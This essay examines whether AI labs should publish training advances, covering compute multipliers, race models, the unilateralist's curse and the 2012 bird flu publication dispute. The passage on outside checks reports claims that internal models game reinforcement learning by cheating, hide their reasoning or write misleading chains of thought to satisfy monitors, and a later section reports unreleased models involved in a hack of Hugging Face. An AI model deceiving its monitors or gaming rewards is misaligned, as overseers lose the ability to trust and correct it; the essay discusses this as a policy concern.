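# Should AI labs publish advances in reasoning and training algorithms?

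## What a training advance is and what it means to publish one

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind improve their large AI models in two ways. They can buy more chips and gather more data, or they can find a better method of training or running a model with the chips and data they already have. Such a method is called an algorithmic advance. A lab can share it in a paper of a few pages, and anyone with enough chips can then use it. Each time a lab finds an advance, it has to decide whether to publish it right away, publish it later or keep it secret.

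Virologists and cryptographers have already had to decide whether to publish results that might help someone make a dangerous virus or read other people's secret messages, and between them they tried most of the available options. How far their experience applies to AI depends on what a training advance contains, what a rival can do with each part, and how long an advance stays valuable if kept secret.

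### From predicting text to reasoning

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the model outputs gibberish. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives the model a passage, and has it assign a probability to every token that could come next. The program then adjusts each weight slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts text well and has learned a good deal of grammar, facts and even arithmetic, because they all help with prediction.

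A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task such as a mathematics problem or a program. A checker scores each attempt by whether the answer matches the known answer or the program passes its tests. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Much of the method's appeal is that developers need only a way to recognise a correct solution and don't have to write one out.

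Reasoning models come from applying reinforcement learning heavily to models that write out their working. Such a model produces a chain of thought, sometimes a very long one, before its answer, and training rewards the chains that end in correct answers. Users can also get better answers by letting the model write for longer, which takes more computation per question. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and extra computation at answer time all arrived within the same few months, around when capabilities began to rise faster, so it is hard to attribute the acceleration to any one of them alone.

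### Five things a lab can disclose

Openness comes in degrees. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) divides the decision into what a lab releases, when, and to whom. A training advance has at least five parts that a lab could release.

The least a lab can disclose is that it achieved a result. A rival then knows that the goal is achievable and what its own researchers should work on, but has to find the method alone. Labs guard even this sort of information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential details that might speed up its rivals' work, which fits a safety motive and a commercial one equally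 well.

The second thing a lab can publish is the idea. "Use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check" fits in one sentence, and a competent team could start experimenting with it the same week, but the experiments are expensive. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that progress comes from trying ideas and seeing which ones work. Researchers without computing power cannot find out which of their ideas work. Many ideas also fail only after passing small tests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." An idea that a leading lab has already used in a large model is therefore worth far more to a rival than the same idea untested.

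The full recipe adds the settings, the data, the order of the stages and sometimes the attempts that failed. A team with the recipe, the chips and comparable data can expect to reproduce the result, and a list of failed attempts helps it avoid repeating them. A single setting can matter a great deal. An influential 2020 rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text called for too little text, and DeepMind published a correction, the "Chinchilla" rule, in 2022. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that the correction cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scales, assuming that developers had followed the older rule. Developers can apply the published correction with almost no effort, without repeating the many costly training runs it took to find the mistake.

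Publishing code saves rivals the work of reimplementing a method and fixing the bugs that come with it. Code matters most when the advance is a piece of engineering, such as FlashAttention, a freely available program that manages a chip's memory better. It sped up some training setups about threefold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Small teams gain more from published code than large labs, which could have written their own.

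Publishing a model's weights is different from publishing the method used to train it. Anyone with the weights can immediately run the model, adapt it, or remove its safeguards without paying for the original training. But the weights do not show how the developer produced them, and an open-weight model may rely on an unpublished method. Weights also make distillation easy. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, a small model called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training computation. Distillation needs only the stronger model's outputs, so others can obtain some of a lab's advance through paid access to its product, even if the lab publishes nothing.

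Labs release these parts in many combinations. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in 2024 without publishing the method. A few months later, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a model's weights and a description of how it was trained.

### How long a secret keeps its value

Researchers express the size of an advance as a compute multiplier. If the old method needs computation C to reach some level of performance and the new one needs C/m, the multiplier is m. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives the example of a coding test score that used to cost $10 million and costs $5 million with a multiplier of 2. He says frontier companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and once in a while about 10.

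A multiplier converts into time. Suppose a lab finds a method that cuts training computation threefold and keeps it secret, while the methods open to everyone else improve threefold a year. After twelve months the others have reached, by different routes, the efficiency that the lab had on the first day. The secret was worth a head start of about twelve months. In general, for a multiplier m and a field that improves by a factor g each year,

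head start in years = log m ÷ log g.

Independent rediscovery shortens the head start. If a second group finds the same method after four months and uses or publishes it, the head start over that group is four months, even if the formula gives a longer one.

Rivals can also make up the difference by spending more on computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. A rival growing at that rate would triple its computation in about eight months. The gains from separate methods also don't always multiply when the methods are combined. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9 from a set of improvements used together, whereas the product of their separate gains was 21.7. A secret method may therefore add less to the methods a rival already uses than its headline figure implies.

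The threefold annual rate in the example is close to a long-standing estimate. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* covered 231 models and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The newest pooled estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), is a little lower. It combines four earlier estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. At 2.5-fold a year, a secret threefold gain equals about 14 months of progress.

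That figure is based mainly on the falling price at which open-weight models reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. This price reflects the cost of running a model, so it is more relevant to Tadepalli's question of whether AI research could speed itself up than to the value of a training secret. The other three inputs concern training and range from about 9% a year to about 2.7-fold.

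Estimates vary this much because nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers usually infer it as the gain in capability that growth in training computation does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists infer productivity. Researchers collect models, estimate how much computation each one took, since many labs no longer disclose it, and fit a trend. With so few data points, the results can be absurd. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out a month after a rival model of similar performance and used about a fifth of the computation. If that pace continued for a year, the gain would be more than 200-million-fold.

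The estimates also measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible, in which entrants document every record and the data stay fixed. Epoch AI's estimate aims to cover everything, including better data and reinforcement learning, and is a best guess with very wide margins. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the cheapest model at an already attained level of capability gets cheaper.

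| Estimate | Improvement per year | Head start from a threefold multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach: small models, fixed data | 1.6× | about 28 months |
| Tadepalli: pooled estimate | 2.5× (1.5× to 7.5×) | about 14 months (under 7 to over 30) |
| Epoch AI: all training, data included | 10× (2× to 50×) | about 6 months (3 to 19) |
| MIRI: catching up to a known level | 60× | about 3 months |

The lower rows are arguably the relevant ones for a lab worried about followers, since a follower can use better data and may learn from the leader's outputs. These rates are all historical. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that faster growth in training computation does not explain the increase. If the rest of the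 field has sped up as well, secrets are losing their value faster than the table implies.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. At the frontier, computation explained 80 to 90% of performance. Across all the models, methods particular to one company explained 14 to 18% of the differences, and among smaller models some developers got up to 61 times as much out of the same computation as others. On this evidence, secret methods help a company build a good model cheaply more than they help it build the best model in the world. But the data end early in the era of reasoning models, and Epoch AI puts the gain from the first of those at roughly tenfold on some tests.

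### Forms of review

Between immediate publication and permanent secrecy lie several arrangements, which differ mainly in who decides and whether anyone can enforce the decision.

- Voluntary review: researchers submit a paper for examination before publication, and no law obliges them to follow the advice.
- Embargo: a lab or journal holds a finished paper back for a fixed period.
- Moratorium: researchers agree to halt a kind of research, or a funder or government imposes the halt.
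- Secrecy order: the US government forbids an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application.
- Export control: a government requires a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad.
- Staged release: a developer publishes weaker versions first and stronger ones later, and studies the effects in between.
- Tiered access: everyone can read the paper, but only vetted applicants get the sensitive details.

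### The open tradition

AI developed as an academic field, and its researchers expected to read each other's work for free. Whittlestone and Ovadya describe the 2018 backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that planned to charge readers. They also note that a growing number of conferences asked authors for code and data.

The best-known product of this tradition is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. A team of mostly Google researchers described it in *Attention Is All You Need* in June 2017. The standard design until then, the LSTM, processed a passage one word at a time. The Transformer processes all the words at once and computes how strongly each one bears on every other, which suits modern chips far better. The paper gave the idea and the settings, and the team released the code. Google's BERT, a Transformer released in October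 2018, set records on eleven language tasks, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). OpenAI also used the paper's design to build its GPT (generative pre-trained transformer) models.

When Google published the Transformer, it could hardly have known how much it was giving away. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 training runs and 352-fold at the scale of 2023, though they extrapolate from much smaller experiments. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, which DeepMind published, together account for 88% of the efficiency gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

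Even at its most open, the field rarely published everything. Whittlestone and Ovadya observed in 2019 that labs often left out the models, data and code needed for a straightforward replication, frequently for practical or commercial reasons. Commercial reasons mattered more after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, describes a field turning from research to products. Its example is a 2025 update to ChatGPT's main model that OpenAI shipped with a few sentences of release notes.

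## The arguments for publishing and for withholding

AI labs became more secretive after 2022 largely because secrecy was good for business. The debate over whether secrecy is also good for everyone else began years before reasoning models existed. It was often about other disclosures, such as software flaws or finished models, so some of the arguments apply better than others to training methods.

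### Faster science, fewer mistakes and shared power

The oldest argument for publishing is that it makes science faster and cheaper. Economists call an algorithm a non-rival good because one lab can use it without leaving less for the others. If ten labs each spend a month of computing on the same bad idea, a paper about the first failure could have saved nine of those months. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) adds that an open lab can hire better people, because researchers build their reputations through papers and prefer employers who let them publish.

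The argument assumes that publishing speeds up the field and that a faster field is good. Economists have long doubted the first assumption. Companies pay for research partly because they expect to profit from being the only ones with the results, and a rule that forced them to share could shrink research budgets. Bostrom's best guess was that one lab's decision to publish more would speed up progress, while the effect of a general rule was unclear. Most people who worry about advanced AI reject the second assumption because they want more time to learn how to control it.

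Publication also exposes mistakes. DeepMind could correct the 2020 rule for dividing a training budget because the rule was public. Bostrom suspects that outside scrutiny helps safety work more than other work. Developers get constant feedback on whether their system is capable but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety. But outsiders who study a published method may work on making it more powerful rather than safer.

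Reinforcement learning gives a concrete reason for outside checks, because a model can sometimes score well by cheating. For the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some described advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading chain of thought to satisfy the people monitoring them. If a training method causes this, outsiders are much more likely to find out when they know what the training rewarded.

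The best reply is that outsiders need the evidence but not the algorithm itself. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares AI labs with drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on side effects but keep their manufacturing routes secret. The comparison works less well for oversight. Doctors can test a pill without knowing how it was made, but a researcher may have to train one model with a method and another without it to learn whether the method teaches concealment.

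The last of these arguments is that if one company alone knows how to build a far better AI, it could gain enormous influence over everyone else. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, arguing that the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Publishing spreads methods, but the other main ingredient of AI is computing power, most of which rich companies and governments already have. Mertens and colleagues found that computing power explains most of the performance at the frontier, so publication alone would probably leave those with the most chips in the lead.

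Publication could even help a small group take the lead if progress is limited by ideas rather than chips. Bostrom gives a toy model in which an AI requires several key ideas and each researcher finds each idea independently. Suppose a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding any given idea in time. A team of 22 then has about a 90% chance. If five ideas are missing, the team has about a 59% chance of finding them all, and the lone researcher has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If other people have already published four of the five, the team's chance rises to 90% and the lone researcher's to 10%. So openness spreads power among more groups, but it also makes it more likely that some unknown small group builds the AI first.

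### Attackers and defenders

The most familiar argument for withholding is that someone will use the result to do harm. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) applies this argument to training methods. It argues that they can let people train powerful models with fewer resources, so governments and developers may need to restrict publication. The usual answer is that publication also warns the people who protect against harm and gives them the means to do it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, broke this disagreement into factors that a researcher can examine separately.

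Shevlane and Dafoe start with whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway. If attackers would have discovered it themselves or learned it from other attackers, publication does little extra damage. Researchers often add that another team will soon publish the same result, but Shevlane and Dafoe want them to leave that out of the decision, because every team could make the same argument and then every team would publish. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. This is sensible if other labs follow the same rule, but a lab that follows it alone may give up the benefits of publishing and delay the result by only a few months.

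The next factor is whether attackers can use what they read. Even knowledge meant for defence can help them, since someone who knows how a detector works can practise evading it. But attackers have to notice the paper, understand it, and have whatever else the attack requires, which might be a laptop or a billion dollars' worth of chips. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who those people are depends on what the lab releases. An insight helps highly skilled groups that nearly found it themselves, code helps less skilled ones, and model weights help people who can't afford the training.

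A warning helps defenders only if they didn't already know about the danger, someone looks for a solution, an effective one exists, and it reaches everyone who needs it. That last step can take an afternoon when one company has to fix its website, or years when every apartment building needs new locks.

In computer security, most of these factors favour disclosure. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes the problem completely, and automatic updates carry it to millions of machines. Attackers would probably have found many of the flaws themselves. Security researchers therefore tell the software's maker first and the public later, and they tend to distrust secrecy. In the 2019 argument over the language model GPT-2, both OpenAI and its critics used terms from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against also adopting the field's conclusions about disclosure.

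Their main reason is that AI often exploits ordinary social habits, which, unlike software, nobody can update over the internet. In one case they describe, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which they have good reasons to keep. Detectors help only partly. Grover's developers found that after a detector had filtered the fake news articles their model wrote, the ones that got through were harder to detect. In other fields, publishing helps defenders even less. Publishing uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s would have helped countries build nuclear bombs but taught them almost nothing about how to survive a nuclear attack.

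Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They consider only deliberate misuse, not accidents, military instability or the ordinary benefits of science.

The framework is hard to apply to a general training method, because such a method has no single misuse. For example, other leading labs may well independently discover a better way of doing reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A fraudster or terrorist group never would, but they also couldn't use the paper without a great many chips. The readers in the Goldilocks zone are companies and governments that have the chips but slightly weaker researchers. Criminals would gain mainly indirectly, by downloading a stronger open-weight model that one of those organisations trained with the method.

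Defenders gain just as indirectly. They can't learn of a specific threat from a paper on reinforcement learning, and no one can write a patch against models that reason better. The same method can train a model to break into computers or to find the security flaws first, so the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders adopt it sooner. Publication clearly helps defenders only when the method itself is dangerous, for instance because it teaches models to hide their reasoning. Researchers elsewhere can then look for a version without the fault, and only the few organisations that train such models have to adopt it.

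People who want openness can point out that secrecy delays some groups more than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models these delays for model weights. In the baseline case, well-funded attackers need about 1.05 years on average to get an equivalent model by other routes, such as theft, distillation or a foreign release, and ordinary defenders need about 1.43 years. After one year of secrecy, the attackers have a 61% chance of having one and the defenders a 50% chance. An immediate release would have added 39 percentage points for the attackers, 50 for the defenders, and nearly 100 for amateur attackers, who have no other route. These rates are assumed, not measured, and each of the four release policies compared comes out best under some of them. Amateurs matter less for a training method, since they can't use it directly.

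The risk of misuse therefore seems a weaker reason to withhold a training method than to withhold weights. The companies and governments that gain most from a published method are the lab's rivals, so the effect on competition matters more.

### Openness and the race between labs

Bostrom's main worry about openness is that it would make the race to build very advanced AI closer. If every lab has the same algorithms, the leader's margin shrinks. Suppose a lab has built such a system and needs another six months to design and test a way of controlling it. A lab that is a year ahead can take that time, but a lab that is one month ahead can do so only if it is willing to let a possibly less careful rival finish first. The same goes for any safety measure that makes the system slower or less capable. Bostrom thought these effects mattered more than any general acceleration of research.

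Bostrom therefore favoured sharing safety techniques and generally welcomed openness about a lab's goals and governance. He thought sharing algorithms and code would be beneficial in the short run but risky near the end of the race to build advanced AI. A lab could in principle publish while advanced AI was far off and stop when it came close, since the early papers would already have spread. But a lab that can stop whenever it likes hasn't committed itself to sharing power. By Bostrom's reasoning, the case for openness is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2017.

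*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can improve its chances by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where a rival's success is as good as its own, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

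Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is an extra *ε* of disaster risk in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when gain and cost are equal, which happens at

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

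or at full safety if that number is above 1. More rivals and more enmity both lower safety. A larger *μ* raises it, because when skill differs a lot between teams, recklessness buys less.

Armstrong and colleagues then gave the teams more information, and found that this tends to raise the chance of disaster. Their formulas give the following probabilities.

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
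|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. With full information, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to full safety. The bottom row is the exception. When enmity is low and teams differ little in skill, full information is safer than each team knowing only about itself, though having no information is still safest.

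In this model, a lab that publishes a training advance reveals how capable it is, which usually raises the risk, and helps its rivals catch up. With *e* = 1, a leader whose known lead falls from 0.4 to 0.1 cuts its safety from 40% to 10%. But publishing may also reduce enmity, since Armstrong and colleagues list shared discoveries among the ways for teams to build trust. We can't tell from the model which effect is largest. The model is also very simple, since the teams choose only once and the first AI decides everything. Some newer work reaches a different conclusion about information. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms find it harder to keep to a cautious pace when they can hide their capabilities.

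In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Bostrom. In Gan's model, labs decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and going slower leaves more time for safety research. A lab that speeds up improves its chance at the commercial prize but counts only its own share of the added danger. A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if the safety benefit is 33 times as large as a common rule would require. If every lab published every capability finding at once, no lab could get ahead, so none would have a competitive reason to hurry, and each would bear in full the danger its research adds to. The labs would then slow to the pace they would have agreed on, without needing an agreement.

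In Gan's illustrative numbers, the final stretch of development then takes 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. Gan takes the 75% from a forecasting group's judgement, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size. The conditions are also hard to meet. If labs delay publication, they keep a head start for the length of the delay, and part of the race returns. Private research has a similar effect. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read the papers too.

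The two analyses differ over what a leader does with its lead. Bostrom imagines a leader that may use its lead to work on safety, so losing it is dangerous. In Gan's model, a lead is mainly a way to win the prize, and labs hurry because they hope to gain a lead. Gan's result also requires all the labs to publish. If only one does, the others get its findings and it gets none of theirs, which is much closer to the situation Bostrom feared.

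### One lab is enough to publish

A lab that is unsure whether a result is dangerous has a reason to wait, because it can still publish later but can't take the result back once other people have copies. While it waits, though, other researchers go without the result, and if a second group finds and publishes it, the first lab can no longer decide whether it becomes public.

The asymmetry gets worse when several labs hold the same result. Suppose ten labs have found the same method, which is too dangerous to publish, and each independently has a 10% chance of judging it safe and publishing it. The chance that all ten withhold it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%, even though every lab means well. With two labs it would be 19%.

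Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains its resemblance to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may well have overestimated what the item was worth. Similarly, the lab that publishes is likely to be the one that most underestimated the danger.

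The 65% depends on the labs making their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same misleading safety test, they are all right or all wrong together, and the chance of publication is only 10%. AI labs hire each other's staff and use many of the same tests, so the figure for ten such labs would probably be between 10% and 65%.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people hold back from acting alone. For example, if the ten labs voted and published only when at least six judged the method safe, the same independent mistakes would lead to publication in about one in 7,000 cases. Requiring all ten to agree would make mistaken publication even rarer, but it would also block more harmless results. If each lab has a 10% chance of wrongly seeing danger in a harmless result, at least one of them would block it 65% of the time.

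*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that much of history's progress came from people who acted against the majority. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues, who concede that they weren't sure universal conformity would have done more good than harm in the past, because other pressures, such as punishment and custom, may already have held people back too much. Commercial interest similarly discourages AI labs from publishing alone, since a training advance is worth money as long as it stays secret. The curse is probably a bigger danger for academic groups and for companies whose business depends on giving models away.

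Voting is also difficult in practice, because a lab that asks its rivals whether a training method is too dangerous to publish has to tell them about the method. In his paper on openness, Bostrom suggests a trusted neutral body that could monitor progress at several organisations and help them coordinate. Such a body could presumably read the methods as well.

### The case against secret development

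A newer set of arguments concerns what the lab itself, rather than outsiders, might do with its discoveries. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made one such argument in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo thought a company might well build one before 2030 and guessed that companies already kept new capabilities to themselves for three to nine months. He expected that they would want to keep AGI secret for longer and would meanwhile use it to build even stronger systems.

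In that case a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Some failures would be hard to catch because the system would try to hide them. If the system turned out to be trustworthy, the same handful of people would control something more powerful than anyone had ever controlled before.

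Kokotajlo had previously opposed openness, for much the same reason as Bostrom, but came to believe that the rivals were already racing about as hard as they could. Secrecy would also hide the work from overseers rather than rivals. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, kept its work from Congress but failed to keep it from the Soviet Union. In October 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Charlotte Stix, who works on AI governance, likewise warned in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* that private development inside companies threatens society. They called for transparency and public oversight.

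On November 24, 2026, Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. The report relies on anonymous sources, so it is better evidence of what employees fear than of what the models can do. But Mills also reported that unreleased models had caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic agreed with part of the criticism, telling Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It also said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

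There are good replies to the case against secrecy. Kokotajlo admits that openness would let some bad actors learn things sooner. Foreign intelligence services may already know a lab's secrets, but the lab's domestic competitors probably know less, and disclosure could speed them up. Some of the dangers would remain even if everybody knew about them, since the same few people would still make the decisions.

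However, Kokotajlo's proposals don't include publishing training recipes. Companies would report what their best internal models can do, publish their arguments that the models are safe, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access. They would keep the model weights secure. A regulator could also inspect the training recipe without showing it to rivals. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Bengio wanted an AI regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. The argument against secret development is therefore a strong reason to disclose capabilities and safety evidence, but a much weaker reason to publish training recipes.

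### Telling safety reasons from commercial ones

A lab that keeps a method secret can nearly always say it did so for safety, and it may be telling the truth. Outsiders can't see its motives, but they can look at what it withholds and what it publishes. A lab concerned with safety is likely to withhold dangerous work no matter who would benefit from publication, while a lab seeking commercial advantage is likely to withhold work that would help rivals or embarrass the firm.

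| What the lab has | If safety is the reason | If commercial advantage is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous result of no use to rivals | Withhold | Publish if it brings prestige |
| A harmless result that helps rivals | Publish | Withhold |
| Evidence that its own models are hard to oversee | Disclose, leaving out dangerous details | Withhold |
| A dangerous method that helps rivals | Withhold | Withhold |

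Most important training advances belong in the bottom row. Publishing a method that cuts the cost of training threefold helps competitors, and anyone who fears a faster race will also call it dangerous. Outsiders can't infer a lab's motive from its decision to withhold such a method, so they have to look at how the lab withholds it.

A lab's claim to be withholding a method for safety is more credible if it shows the method to someone with no commercial use for it, such as a government reviewer, and if it gives a reason and a release date. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* distinguishes information hazards from trade secrets as grounds for withholding, and describes a form of delayed release in which a lab immediately announces that the work exists and why it was done, then releases the rest later. The lab's own use of the method also matters. If a method is too dangerous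 to publish because it makes models harder to oversee, it is also dangerous inside the lab, and a lab that cares about safety should stop training with it until it has fixed the problem.

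## The bird flu papers and the research moratorium of 2012

In a dispute over two papers on bird flu, scientists and governments tried voluntary review, restricted access, a moratorium and an export licence within about six months. Both papers were published anyway, with their data and methods.

The bird flu virus H5N1 spread quickly among poultry but seldom infected people, and nearly everyone who caught it had been close to infected birds. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Nobody knew whether H5N1 could spread easily between mammals, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid two teams to find out. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the other at the University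 of Wisconsin. Each team produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people in flu experiments.

Fouchier announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent a paper to the American journal *Science*. Kawaoka sent one to the British journal *Nature*. The results gave public health officials a good reason to prepare for a natural H5N1 pandemic, but the papers also explained how to make the viruses. Thomas Inglesby, the head of a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, described the stakes at an April 2012 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, published as *Biological Security* (2012). Seasonal flu can infect a billion people in a year. A strain that spread as widely and killed 60% of those infected would kill 600 million, and one a hundred times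 less deadly would still kill 6 million. Nobody knew how deadly the laboratory viruses would be in people.

### A board that could only advise

The journals' editors and reviewers recognised that someone might misuse the results, and the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to examine both papers. The government had formed the board to advise it on legitimate biological research that others could use to cause harm. It has 25 voting members, from fields such as microbiology, public health, law enforcement and scientific publishing, and non-voting members from 15 federal agencies, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

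Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal authority to stop the papers or demand changes. The health department it advised had no power over journals either, and had once tried and failed to talk a journal out of publishing a sensitive paper. Under US policy, the way to keep government-funded basic research out of print was to classify it. Any lesser restriction depended on the authors and editors agreeing to it.

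Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, told the senators that members had voted unanimously in November 2011 against full publication but had split over whether to recommend redacted versions instead. In December the government relayed the board's advice to the journals, asking them to print the conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Board members explained their reasons in a January 2012 article in *Science*, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They thought everyone should know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, so that countries could prepare, but that publishing the details might help a person, group or government make such a virus. They called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences. The board also worried that other laboratories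 might repeat the work and have an accident, but *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes this as a secondary concern at first.

Both teams reluctantly agreed to the redactions, and the journals held the papers back. But researchers who track flu outbreaks might need the missing details, so the plan depended on a secure system for sharing them with people who had a legitimate need. The government said it would set up this system, but it didn't exist yet.

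### The pause and the second vote

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and more than 30 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in their experiments. They defended the work as safe and important, but wanted to give governments and other organisations time to discuss it. During the pause they would not try to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, or experiment with live viruses that already spread between ferrets. NIH and other US agencies also promised to observe the pause. NIH had paid for both studies, so its promise gave the researchers some financial reason to keep theirs.

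The board had discussed a moratorium on publishing results of this kind, whereas the researchers' pause applied only to further experiments. The experiments in the two papers were already finished.

In February the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including some people directly involved and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. They agreed that redacting these two papers wasn't workable, and that it would be better for public health to publish them in full after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public. They also wanted the pause to continue until the authorities had settled the safety conditions for further experiments.

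The authors revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. Keim said the votes differed because Kawaoka's team had built on a less dangerous virus.

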